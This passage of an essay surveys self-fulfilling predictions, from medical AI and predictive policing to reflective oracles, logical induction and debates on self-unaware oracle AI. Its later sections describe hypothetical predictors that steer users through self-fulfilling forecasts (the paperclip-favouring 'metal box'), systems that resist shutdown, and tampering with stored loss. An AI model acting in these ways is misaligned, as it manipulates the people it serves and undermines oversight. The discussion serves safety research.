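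*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. In the radiotherapy hospital, these would be the only new patients whose outcomes provide any information about what the old rule would have achieved. There might be very few of them, and a doctor who overrides the model may have chosen an unusually strong patient.

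American and European regulators have begun planning to monitor medical AI after its release. Van Amsterdam and colleagues read these plans as focusing mostly on predictive performance, a measure that fails in this case.

### Who answers for the outcome

Nobody in the radiotherapy hospital wanted patients to die sooner. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, trace such outcomes to what they call a process mistake, in which people treat something as beyond their influence when their own use of a prediction affects it. The modeller can sincerely say that her job was only to predict the result, and the manager who used the forecast can say that he was planning for an outcome he expected, not trying to cause it. Organisations make this worse when they separate the analysts who build a model from the managers who act on it, as some business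 advice encourages.

A self-fulfilling prediction also gives people no reason to question it. An ordinary mistake eventually produces a surprise, but a self-fulfilling prediction appears to be confirmed because the expected outcome occurs. That outcome then becomes part of the data for the next forecast, so the mistake can continue.

King and Mertens discuss police departments that use software to predict where crime will be high. Extra patrols in a predicted hotspot may record more crime there even if people's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and a department sends its only patrol each day to one of them, chosen at random in proportion to past records. If the patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes, the records behave like Pólya's urn and may settle at almost any split between the districts. If the patrols instead deterred offenders, and someone measured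 crime independently, the prediction of high crime might turn out false because of the patrols it prompted.

Their main example from the field is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that a test had identified them as about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, these pupils had gained significantly more on an IQ test than the others. The predictions contained no information about the children, so any difference must have come from chance or from how the teachers used the predictions. King and Mertens cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

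A prediction can help bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient because tests predict a poor outcome. The patient dies, and might have died even with continued treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, and "transformative" if it changes the outcome itself. An operative prophecy may do the patient no harm, but it still stops doctors from learning whether the tests were right.

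The coma case also shows that ignorance isn't essential. The medical team knows that its prognosis will lead to the withdrawal of life support, and can be asked to defend that decision. It is harder to hold people accountable when they don't realise they are making a decision. King and Mertens compare this with unconscious bias, where people may not be fully answerable for an effect they haven't noticed but can still work to become aware of it. That seems too little to ask of a developer who already knows that a hospital will attach a treatment rule to the forecasts.

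Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictive systems of this kind place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. They think that researchers on algorithmic fairness have concentrated on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to predictions that shape the world. A credit score that is equally accurate for every social group could still cause some of the defaults it predicts. One party cannot always meet these responsibilities alone. The developer of the radiotherapy model may be the first to suspect that it does harm, but only the hospital can run the trial, because only the hospital can decide which of its doctors see the forecasts.

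## The predictor that must predict itself

The radiotherapy model predicted only survival, so it never had to predict its own output. But when a predictor answers questions about the world in general, some of the events it is asked about depend on its forecasts. To forecast those events, it may first have to predict what its forecast will be.

### A world that does the opposite

Suppose a predictor reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability p that the next digit is 1. A contrarian world outputs 0 whenever p is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. The predictor's quadratic loss is then at least 0.25 on every digit, so it would do no worse by always giving a probability of 50 per cent.

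Suppose the predictor uses Laplace's rule, which gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 after k ones in n digits. The first forecast is 1/2, so the world outputs 0. The next is 1/3, so it outputs 1. The next two forecasts are 1/2 and 2/5, and the string keeps alternating between 0 and 1 forever. Laplace's rule never predicts this simple pattern better than a coin flip would. A predictor that could detect the alternation would face a different string, because the world computes each digit from whichever predictor is being used.

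*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* states the general result that for every computable predictor (one that a program can carry out), there is a computable sequence that it cannot predict at all. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation, after Georg Cantor's method of building a sequence that differs from the nth sequence on a list at the nth place. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it eventually predicts every computable pattern correctly. The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor is universally reliable.

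A contrarian program can't defy Solomonoff induction, because it would have to run the predictor to find out what to defy, and Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. But the same fact prevents Solomonoff induction from considering worlds that contain it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why. The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are processes whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. The weighted mixture of all these hypotheses is itself such a process. A forecast, however, is the ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can go up and down as both parts rise. A program can approach the forecast in the limit, but it can't compute a bound on its remaining error. The hypotheses therefore don't include every world whose next digit depends on the forecast.

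AIXI has the same limitation. Replacing the ideal with a computable approximation doesn't help either, because according to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no such approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run.

A stronger computer doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the predictor has a device that reveals whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. It can now compute the forecasts it couldn't before, but even with the device it can't compute the best predictor for worlds that also contain the device. Kusum notes that the same is true of any device whose answers are fixed.

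### An oracle that answers at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the problem by letting the device randomise. An oracle here is an imaginary device that a program can consult, as in the theory of computation, not a question-answering AI system. Each query is about whether a machine M outputs 1 with probability greater than a threshold p. A reflective oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p. M can consult the same oracle, even about itself.

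Suppose M asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. When x is below 0.5, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always say yes. When x is above 0.5, the oracle should always say no. Only x = 0.5 is consistent, because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may randomise only when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to say yes 70 per cent of the time.

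M cannot contradict the oracle because each query returns only a fresh random sample. A machine that could calculate x could contradict that number instead. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses such a machine to prove that reflective oracles cannot be used to determine which programs stop.

A reflective oracle has to satisfy infinitely many queries at once, so its existence needs a proof. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two lists, one giving the probability of a yes for each query and the other the probability that each machine outputs 1. They then define a rule that updates both lists. The rule recalculates each machine's probability from the machine's next step of computation. It sets a query's probability of a yes to 1 if the machine's probability is above the query's threshold, to 0 if it is below, and to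 any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

Brouwer's theorem, which Simon used for election forecasts, requires a continuous rule, and this one jumps at the threshold. The proof instead uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers rules that permit a range of results. Allowing every number at the threshold fills the gap where the answer jumps. The theorem then guarantees that there is a pair of lists the rule can leave unchanged, and this pair describes a reflective oracle.

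The proof doesn't show how to find one, but Leike and colleagues do so with a search. At stage k, it assigns rounded answers to the first k queries, runs the machines for k steps to look for contradictions, and backtracks if it finds one. The answers eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have.

The definition allows many reflective oracles. If a machine asks the same question about itself and copies the answer, the oracle can answer yes every time, no every time, or yes half the time, all consistent with the definition. These are fixed points like the bank's, and something outside the definition has to select one.

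The same freedom appears in games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that can read each other's code, and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues instead have each player query the oracle about which action has the higher expected payoff. The players then always play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, this means each shows heads half the time. In games with several equilibria, each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

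With a reflective oracle, a Solomonoff-style predictor can belong to its own hypothesis class. Kusum shows that the class also contains every process that a program can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Suppose a process queries the oracle on whether the forecast is above one half and outputs the opposite. Any forecast other than exactly one half then misses the true probability by more than one half. Kusum's convergence theorem implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many misses are this large. So from some point on, the predictor always forecasts exactly one half, and the process outputs random digits.

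### Pricing a sentence about its own price

Reflective oracles require unlimited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could run, though not efficiently. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute, including statements about its own probabilities.

These probabilities work like prices in a prediction market where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. A trader is any strategy for buying and selling that a reasonably fast program can compute. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

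The sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents" has a new version for each day. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true, and anyone who buys a share makes 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the 90 cents.

If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader that bought on each of those days would make at least 21 cents a share, and its profits would grow without limit. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could do the same by selling. No trader can make unlimited profits this way against a logical inductor, and the same argument works for any margin, however small. The price must therefore tend to 80 cents, or to p for a sentence with threshold p.

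The sentence is still true or false each day, depending on which side of 80 cents the price falls. Traders can't exploit this, because their orders must vary continuously with the price, so they can't switch abruptly at 80 cents. A trader who bought every day would profit if the sentence were true much more often than 80 per cent of the time, and one who sold every day would profit if it were true much less often. The proportion of true sentences therefore has to keep returning to about 80 per cent. To the traders, the last digits of the price act like the random draw in a reflective oracle.

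The version with a threshold of one half is true only on days when the reasoner thinks it unlikely. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares it to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged on a day when he doesn't expect it.

The guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the prices converge are poor, so a logical inductor might misprice such sentences for a very long time.

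### Five dollars or ten

A good forecast of one's own behaviour can make it harder to choose. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it might calculate the probability of each result given that it takes the ten:

P(result | ten) = P(result and ten)/P(ten) = 0/0.

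The calculation gives no answer. An agent that uses logic instead of probability can get an answer, but a bad one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. If the search ends without finding such a proof, it takes the ten. The agent receives whichever bill it takes.

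Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The argument that the agent takes the five runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of the search.
2. The agent finds the proof and, because 5 is more than 0, takes the five.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten. In logic, "if X then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
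5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this itself by going through lines 1 to 4.
6. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The agent's system can therefore prove S.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds that proof and takes the five.

Every step is valid, and S is true, but the "if" of formal logic doesn't express what would happen if the agent acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking makes the problem worse, because only an agent that searches long enough finds the proof.

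In this simple world, the agent can avoid the problem by looking for short proofs first and taking whichever action they support, because it quickly proves that the ten pays $10. As the world becomes more complicated, calculating the payoffs correctly takes more steps, but a spurious proof doesn't get much longer. If the world is hard enough to predict, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a repair by diagonalisation. The agent defies any proof of its own action, so if it proves that it will take the five, it takes the ten. If the proof system proves only true sentences, no such proof exists, so the agent never has to act on the rule. The rule still blocks line 2 of the argument, because to prove that it would take the five, the agent would first have to prove that it won't find a proof of its own choice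 and defy it, which it can't do. Without a rule like this, an adversary could make the agent take any action by showing it the right proof.

Another suggestion is that no real agent can be certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. That removes the division by zero but doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95 per cent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged, so it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The agent therefore calculates that the best action is expensive, even though the action is only evidence of the damage and doesn't cause it.

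An agent can also force itself to try every action occasionally, a method called epsilon-exploration, and so learn what it gets for taking the ten. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Exploration can mislead too, because an action may have different results when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a theft that the applicant commits at random, so stealing may look profitable, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

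Without exploration, a false belief about an action can persist because it keeps the agent from taking that action. Suppose the forecaster of bank failures considers announcing a 10 per cent chance that the shaky bank will fail, but believes that depositors would suspect a cover-up and withdraw their money anyway. It announces 95 per cent instead, and the bank fails. The forecaster is wrong about how depositors would respond to the 10 per cent announcement, but it never makes that announcement, so no outcome can correct its belief.

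### Agents that expect to meet their equals

Leike and colleagues studied agents that learn about one another, and found that untested beliefs can also survive in agents with reflective oracles. A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent if its initial beliefs give positive probability to the opponent's actual policy, the opponent's rule for choosing actions. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the opponent is also a Bayesian player, because the best response to a set of policies often lies outside the set.

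Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and defect from then on. The best response is a policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the policies they consider.

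Their solution is the set of all policies that a program can compute with a reflective oracle. It includes every ordinary computable policy and the best response to any suitable beliefs about the set. The proof assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and a computable rule for discounting future rewards. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, so these players do too, provided they know which game they are playing and that their opponents are Bayesian.

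Without that knowledge, they can fail even at matching pennies. Suppose the first player repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, but could win them all by always showing heads. The second could raise its share from one third to two thirds by always showing tails. But each believes that any departure from its routine may bring zero reward forever.

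Let h be the probability that the second player assigns to this disaster. Staying with the routine earns the player 1/3 of a point per round, and departing earns at most 1 − h on average, so it never departs if h is above 2/3. While it keeps to the routine, the disaster hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so the player never sees evidence against it. Both players have a grain of truth, but they never reach an equilibrium.

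Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Eventually it picks one under which departing is worthwhile. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in an unknown computable environment, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. They may still have false beliefs about situations they never reach.

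All these agents consult the same oracle. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Leike, Taylor, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify for real-world agents. Two agents with different oracles could resolve the same self-reference differently, and then neither would predict the other correctly.

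### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by searching through future sequences of actions. With two possible actions and twenty steps, there are about a million sequences, before counting the possible observations. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead. It keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy. It evaluates each action by estimating the reward that would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate, so with two possible actions it compares only two estimates.

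*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under suitable assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI has a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its real policy is among those it considers. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this is necessary because its predictions of its own behaviour must converge on that policy. The 2025 work on limit-computable grains of truth uses reflective oracles to provide a suitable set of policies.

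Self-AIXI can have untested beliefs about itself as well as about the world. Suppose it can take $5 on the table or open a door to a room with $10 in it. If it expects that it would leave the $10 there, opening the door seems worthless. So it takes the $5 every time and never discovers that, once inside, it would have taken the $10.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says Catt and colleagues made unjustified assumptions in their attempt to prove that Self-AIXI is optimal in the long run, a gap that Wyeth had already noticed. It proposes to fix this by making the agent explore. The agent picks an action at random with a small probability τ and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. With two actions and a τ of 2 per cent, it takes its preferred action 99 per cent of the time. Exploring in this way brings the agent within a small margin of optimal in the long run without the extra assumptions.

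Self-AIXI has a self-model, but it still treats itself as separate from its environment. It assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it learns nothing about one from the other. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If Self-AIXI thinks its copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, it expects $1.50 from cooperating and $3 from defecting, so it defects. The copy reasons identically, so each gets $1.

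Joint AIXI, the repair that Wyeth and Hutter examined, removes this separation by predicting the agent's actions too. This can harm learning, because a hypothesis now also gains or loses weight for how well it predicts those actions. Suppose one hypothesis predicts every observation correctly but gives each action a probability of only 0.5. Another predicts every action correctly but gives each observation a probability of only 0.6. The second hypothesis gains on the first by a factor of 1.2 per round. After twenty rounds, its relative weight has grown about 38-fold, although it is worse at predicting the environment.

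Joint AIXI fails to learn the environment that repeats its actions partly because some programs stop producing output, which can make Solomonoff's probabilities add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Whether this also works for environments that involve chance is an open problem. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn both kinds of rule when the rule is computable, whatever picks the other digits.

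Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because a program can approximate it in the limit. But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Meulemans and colleagues likewise give their embedded agent a single set of beliefs, about universes that include it. They show that reflective oracles, or their variant called reflective universal inductors, can give such agents the grain of truth they need. In the game against a copy, this agent could believe that the two copies act alike in every possible universe. It would then expect $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it would cooperate.

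That answer depends on the agent treating its own action as evidence about the rest of the universe, which is also why the best action looked bad in the cosmic-ray example. If an agent believes it would take an action only when damaged, it judges that action by what would happen if it were damaged, and may reject a good action for that reason alone.

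## The oracle with no concept of itself

Meulemans and colleagues' agent counts itself as part of the universe it predicts, so it has to reason about its own actions. In 2019 Steven Byrnes suggested the opposite, an oracle with no concept of itself, in his post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*. It was his first attempt at an original contribution to AI safety, and he labelled it preliminary brainstorming.

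### A world-model without a "me"

Developers train Byrnes's oracle by self-supervised learning, hiding parts of a data file and having the system fill them in from the rest. With enough data, such as the whole internet, the system would build a detailed model of the world. Byrnes calls it self-unaware if that model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects. A self-unaware system running on a supercomputer in Mexico may learn from news stories that an AI project is using that supercomputer, but it won't conclude that it is that project. By contrast, a robot trained by reinforcement learning marks certain events in its model as its own actions.

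The operators can't ask such a system for help, because it has no notion of being asked. Instead they write a program that searches its world-model. To look for a cancer cure, the program finds the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines an immune therapy with a blood therapy, and the operators would then try that combination.

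Byrnes thought this was about as safe as anyone could hope for. To manipulate people or prevent its own shutdown, a system has to connect its computation with events outside it. It needs to know, for example, that it wrote a 1 in a certain register, and that programmers who see a 1 there behave differently. Keeping all information about programmers out of the training data seems very hard. One commenter had worked for a company that removed identifying details from its users' data to the legal standard and could still narrow each customer down to about three people. Byrnes proposed withholding the knowledge about the register instead, by isolating the world-model from any record of how the computer builds and consults it.

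Limiting the query to what ordinary researchers might plausibly do provides some protection, because a search for any event that ends cancer could turn up a plague that kills everyone. Byrnes acknowledged that the oracle might leave out a deadly side effect as an irrelevant detail. He expected operators to catch this by checking each scenario's probability and asking how the therapy would affect life expectancy.

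He had to correct two of his examples. In one, he claimed that any system is self-unaware if it takes an input, performs a deterministic computation and prints an output, because the answer is the same wherever the computation happens. He later added that this was wrong by his own definition, since a deterministic program can still contain a description of itself and its effects.

His other example was an unlimited computer that runs Solomonoff induction on the internet. He had thought its world-model would never contain the statement that it was such a computer. But Solomonoff induction selects among programs, and the program that predicts best may have a concept of itself even though the selection procedure has none. Byrnes conceded that the answer wasn't obvious.

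One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but claimed that nobody has any idea how to build one. Training any predictor may give it the concept of itself that the designers want to exclude, because a system that affects the world can often predict it better by representing its own effects.

Byrnes hoped that programmers could label some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system, then verify that the two never mix. But in a neural network, training determines what the variables represent, so programmers don't know which ones to label. Byrnes also described a system that would fit his definition, though he acknowledged that it wasn't realistic. Its developers would list a vast number of possible world-models, none with an element marked "me", and weight each one by how well it predicted the data.

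Another commenter objected that a process can promote its own survival without a concept of itself, as in evolution. If developers shut down some prediction projects and copy others, projects whose answers happen to encourage people to keep them will become more common. Byrnes replied that such a process only repeats what has worked before, and that the unusual danger comes from planning an action for its effects. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' experiments exploited their influence through this kind of selection, without planning.

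### When the predictor meets itself

Maxwell's predictor, which he calls "dualist", models itself only as one more object in the world. It may have learned that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic makes accurate forecasts, without identifying that machine as itself. Maxwell compares it to an aspiring neuroscientist, who has a brain but still has to learn about brains by observation. He expected machine-learning systems to be like this by default, because an algorithm given data about itself looks for patterns in that data as it would in any other.

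Maxwell's predictor models the world coarsely and adds detail wherever it would improve the forecast. If next year's wheat price depends heavily on what the Predict-O-Matic announces, the predictor simulates the Predict-O-Matic. The simulated machine must make the same forecast, so it starts its own simulation, and so on without end. Maxwell calls this a hall of mirrors. A naively designed predictor would never answer, which he considers useless but not necessarily dangerous. A better design might detect the wasted computation and switch to a cruder model, such as one based on the machine's track record.

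Even a crude model can produce alarming forecasts. If the machine has often made gloomy predictions that came true, the predictor may forecast more of them. Maxwell argued that the predictor wouldn't have selected this forecast for being self-fulfilling, and that people could ask whether the trend would continue if they took a particular action.

He thought that a predictor would need an extra step to search for self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a famous stock analyst is about to write that a share is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. She realises that her column would make investors sell, which would make the forecast false, so she looks for a forecast that would stay true after publication. To do the same, a predictor would need its draft forecast as an input, and it has no draft while it is still working out its first answer. Demski replied that a predictor might still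 be able to predict its own answer fairly well before giving it, if its answers had become predictable enough.

### Whether a self-model is simpler

Evan Hubinger objected that training wouldn't produce a dualist predictor, because machine learning favours models with short descriptions. A dualist predictor with a good self-model stores the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its self-model of the Predict-O-Matic. Using one mechanism for both would be much simpler. Hubinger equated this sharing with what Maxwell calls an "ego", which means that the predictor treats itself as special within its own world-model.

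Maxwell answered that the predictor's code isn't in the data that training tries to compress. A file-compression program, for example, has no special ability to compress its own source code. Hubinger replied that the relevant simplicity is that of the model, not the data. Programmers of modern systems don't hand-write a separate component for making predictions. They specify a general architecture, and training determines how the model predicts, so the information about how to predict counts towards the model's length.

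Hubinger seems right about what training simplifies. If the prediction machinery takes a million bits to describe and a detailed self-model would take another million, a self-model that referred back to the machinery in a hundred bits would nearly halve the total. But this saves bits only if the predictor needs a detailed self-model, and Hubinger was assuming that the training data contained enough information about the predictor to make one necessary. If people wrote all the data before the predictor existed, a rough summary of how such machines behave might be enough, and that might also take only a hundred bits.

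Sharing also shortens the description without reducing the computation. To work out what the Predict-O-Matic will say, the predictor still has to run the shared machinery again, which leads back to the regress of predicting its own predictions. A network with a fixed amount of computation per answer can't fit a complete second run inside the first, so training might favour the rough summary even when the data contain information about the predictor.

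Maxwell also argued that a predictor can share a mechanism with its self-model without recognising itself. Someone who often sees a stapler in different parts of an office can assume that all the staplers work alike without concluding that they are the same one. A predictor could likewise use its own machinery to model every machine of its design without identifying any of them as itself. Favouring simple models therefore doesn't seem to guarantee an ego, but Hubinger still thought it would rule out dualism. Neither offered measurements, though researchers have since tested what language models know about themselves.

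The disagreement matters less for self-fulfilling predictions, because a predictor that accurately models both the Predict-O-Matic and the public's response to it can find a fixed point without a concept of itself.

### Fixed points without self-awareness

Maxwell came to a similar view in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019). A predictor with no concept of itself can still make self-fulfilling prophecies if it believes that some other predictor is always right. Suppose predictor A is forecasting whether the shaky bank will fail, and it expects depositors to consult predictor B, which has always been right. A writes a story about the coming month and revises it until it is consistent.

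In the first draft, B announces a 40 per cent chance of failure, which frightens depositors and raises the chance to 70 per cent. That conflicts with B's record, so A changes the announcement to 70 per cent. This raises the chance again, and A keeps revising until B announces 95 per cent and the story is consistent. A has found a fixed point without representing itself. B could be a rival machine, or one that A predicts somebody will build.

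Maxwell doubted that the revisions would always work out this way. Changing B's announcement to match the outcome removes one inconsistency but may create another, because depositors would respond differently to the new announcement. A program that accepts only improvements might get stuck. But fixed points are among the most plausible stories, so a good search will tend to find one. A program could also start with a million stories in which B gives different answers and discard those in which B is wrong, leaving only stories with self-fulfilling answers.

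This filtering distorts A's expectations about B. Suppose B is equally likely to announce that a struggling company will recover or that it will collapse. Announcements of recovery come true half the time and announcements of collapse always do, so A discards half of the recovery stories and none of the collapse stories. A then assigns twice as much probability to B announcing collapse as to B announcing recovery, only because announcements of collapse are more reliably self-fulfilling.

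Nested simulations can also lead to a fixed point. If the predictor's estimate of its own computing power is accurate, the outermost simulation may use up all that power and crash first. But suppose each predictor underestimates its power and simulates a weaker version of itself, until the innermost one crashes. The next one out then predicts a world in which nobody receives a forecast, and gives the event, say, an 80 per cent chance. The predictor outside that one calculates how likely the event is if people hear "80 per cent", and each predictor further out does the same with the forecast from the one inside it.

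With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the successive answers are 80, 60, 50, 45 and 42.5 per cent, which approach the fixed point at 40. The outermost predictor outputs the last of these without having searched for a fixed point. The answers don't always converge, however. In Perdomo and colleagues' counterexample, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent, so the final answer would depend on whether the number of layers is odd or even.

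Operators can produce the same sequence by asking the same question repeatedly. After each answer, the predictor learns what it said and takes the public's response into account. The changing answers puzzle the operators, who keep asking until the answer reaches a fixed point. Only the input data change between forecasts, whereas the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied updates the model. Two predictors with no self-knowledge could also produce this sequence by reading each other's forecasts. Demski had suggested that a predictor might foresee the whole sequence and skip to the end. Maxwell thought that even then, a detailed enough forecast would describe the process, which could help people avoid an unwanted outcome.

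### The metal box

Maxwell awarded a commenter called Bunthut his prize for explaining how a dualist predictor might go wrong. Bunthut described a predictor in whose world model the metal box on its owner's desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The predictor is that box, but its model doesn't represent this, and it doesn't have the goal of making paperclips.

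The owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for 100 years. Suppose that 20, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points, because the owner takes more trouble to secure his records when he hears a higher figure. The predictor reasons as follows:

1. The records' chance of survival depends on how much effort the owner makes to secure them.
2. His effort depends on what the box tells him.
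3. The box makes only self-fulfilling prophecies, so it will say 20, 60 or 90 per cent.
4. The less secure his digital records are, the more he will keep on paper and the more paperclips he will need.
5. The box will therefore say 20 per cent, and the chance of survival will be 20 per cent.

The predictor answers 20 per cent, its honest estimate. The owner neglects his digital records and buys paper, so the estimate is correct. The box's behaviour also matches the predictor's beliefs about it.

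The belief came true because the predictor used it. If the predictor had believed that the box favours whichever prophecy saves the most records, it would have answered 90 per cent and confirmed that belief instead. The belief about the box is also a self-fulfilling prediction, and it determines which answer the owner gets. It avoids the hall of mirrors too, because the predictor doesn't have to simulate itself in detail. As Bunthut put it, "by believing it is simple, it becomes simple", since a crude model of the box is accurate once the predictor relies on it.

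The example doesn't explain how the predictor came to believe this about the box. When a question has only one fixed point, every theory of how the box selects fixed points gives the same answer, so a record of such questions wouldn't favour the paperclip theory. But if a few early answers happened to lead to more paperclips, the theory would gain support, and each answer based on it would add to that support. Early luck could then have a lasting effect, as in Pólya's urn.

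Conditional questions don't always help. Suppose the owner asks whether his records would survive if he bought a second hard drive. In most futures where he buys one, he may do so because of another prediction from the box. The predictor forecasts that the box's predictions will increase the number of paperclips, so it may also forecast that the drive won't save his records. Bunthut suggested asking only about actions that the owner will take immediately, before he can receive any new information. A problem remains when many people act on forecasts from their own predictors.

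### What Byrnes withdrew

Byrnes had become less confident in his own proposal before Maxwell's posts. He soon decided that self-unawareness was probably unnecessary and might make a system worse at modelling the world, since knowing how it came to believe something seems useful. In August 2019, his *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* described one way a system trained only to predict could become manipulative.

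The danger arises when a system's answers affect its later inputs. Suppose developers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then give it articles about whatever material it names. It is considering pyrite and hematite, and articles about pyrite tend to be stranger and less plausible than those about hematite. If the system chooses the answer that makes the whole sequence of answer and articles seem most plausible, the articles it expects to receive will count against pyrite.

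A commenter called interstice pointed out that this would be illogical. Suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 60 per cent, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely articles, and hematite 40 per cent, followed by one of ten. Each pyrite sequence then has a probability of 0.06 per cent and each hematite sequence 4 per cent, but the pyrite sequences still add up to 60 per cent. A system that samples from its probabilities will therefore name pyrite 60 per cent of the time, however strange the articles are.

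Byrnes agreed but thought a system relying on rules of thumb might still make this mistake, as people do when they reject a likely event because it would have bizarre consequences. He wanted to stop such a system from connecting its own processing with what it knew about how people use AI. He still liked self-unawareness as a way to do this, but he couldn't define it precisely.

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes withdrew more of his original proposal. He no longer expected prediction alone to produce a generally intelligent system. The predictor would be one part of a larger agent, and he thought making the whole agent safe was far more urgent. He also called the term "self-awareness" his first and biggest mistake. He had meant to exclude computations that a system performs because of their anticipated effects outside the program.

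A system can be self-aware in some sense without performing such computations. Suppose developers train a predictor to predict a record of its own internal activity. It remains harmless in this respect if it only tries to predict each record and doesn't change its activity to make the next record easier to predict.

The 2021 post is also relevant to Wei Dai's worry that a system might tamper with its stored loss. Byrnes argued that ordinary gradient training gives some protection, because it computes gradients through the intended program and not through hardware faults. If a system happened to corrupt the memory that stores its loss, gradient training would be as likely to remove that behavior as to strengthen it, whereas trial-and-error training would strengthen it.

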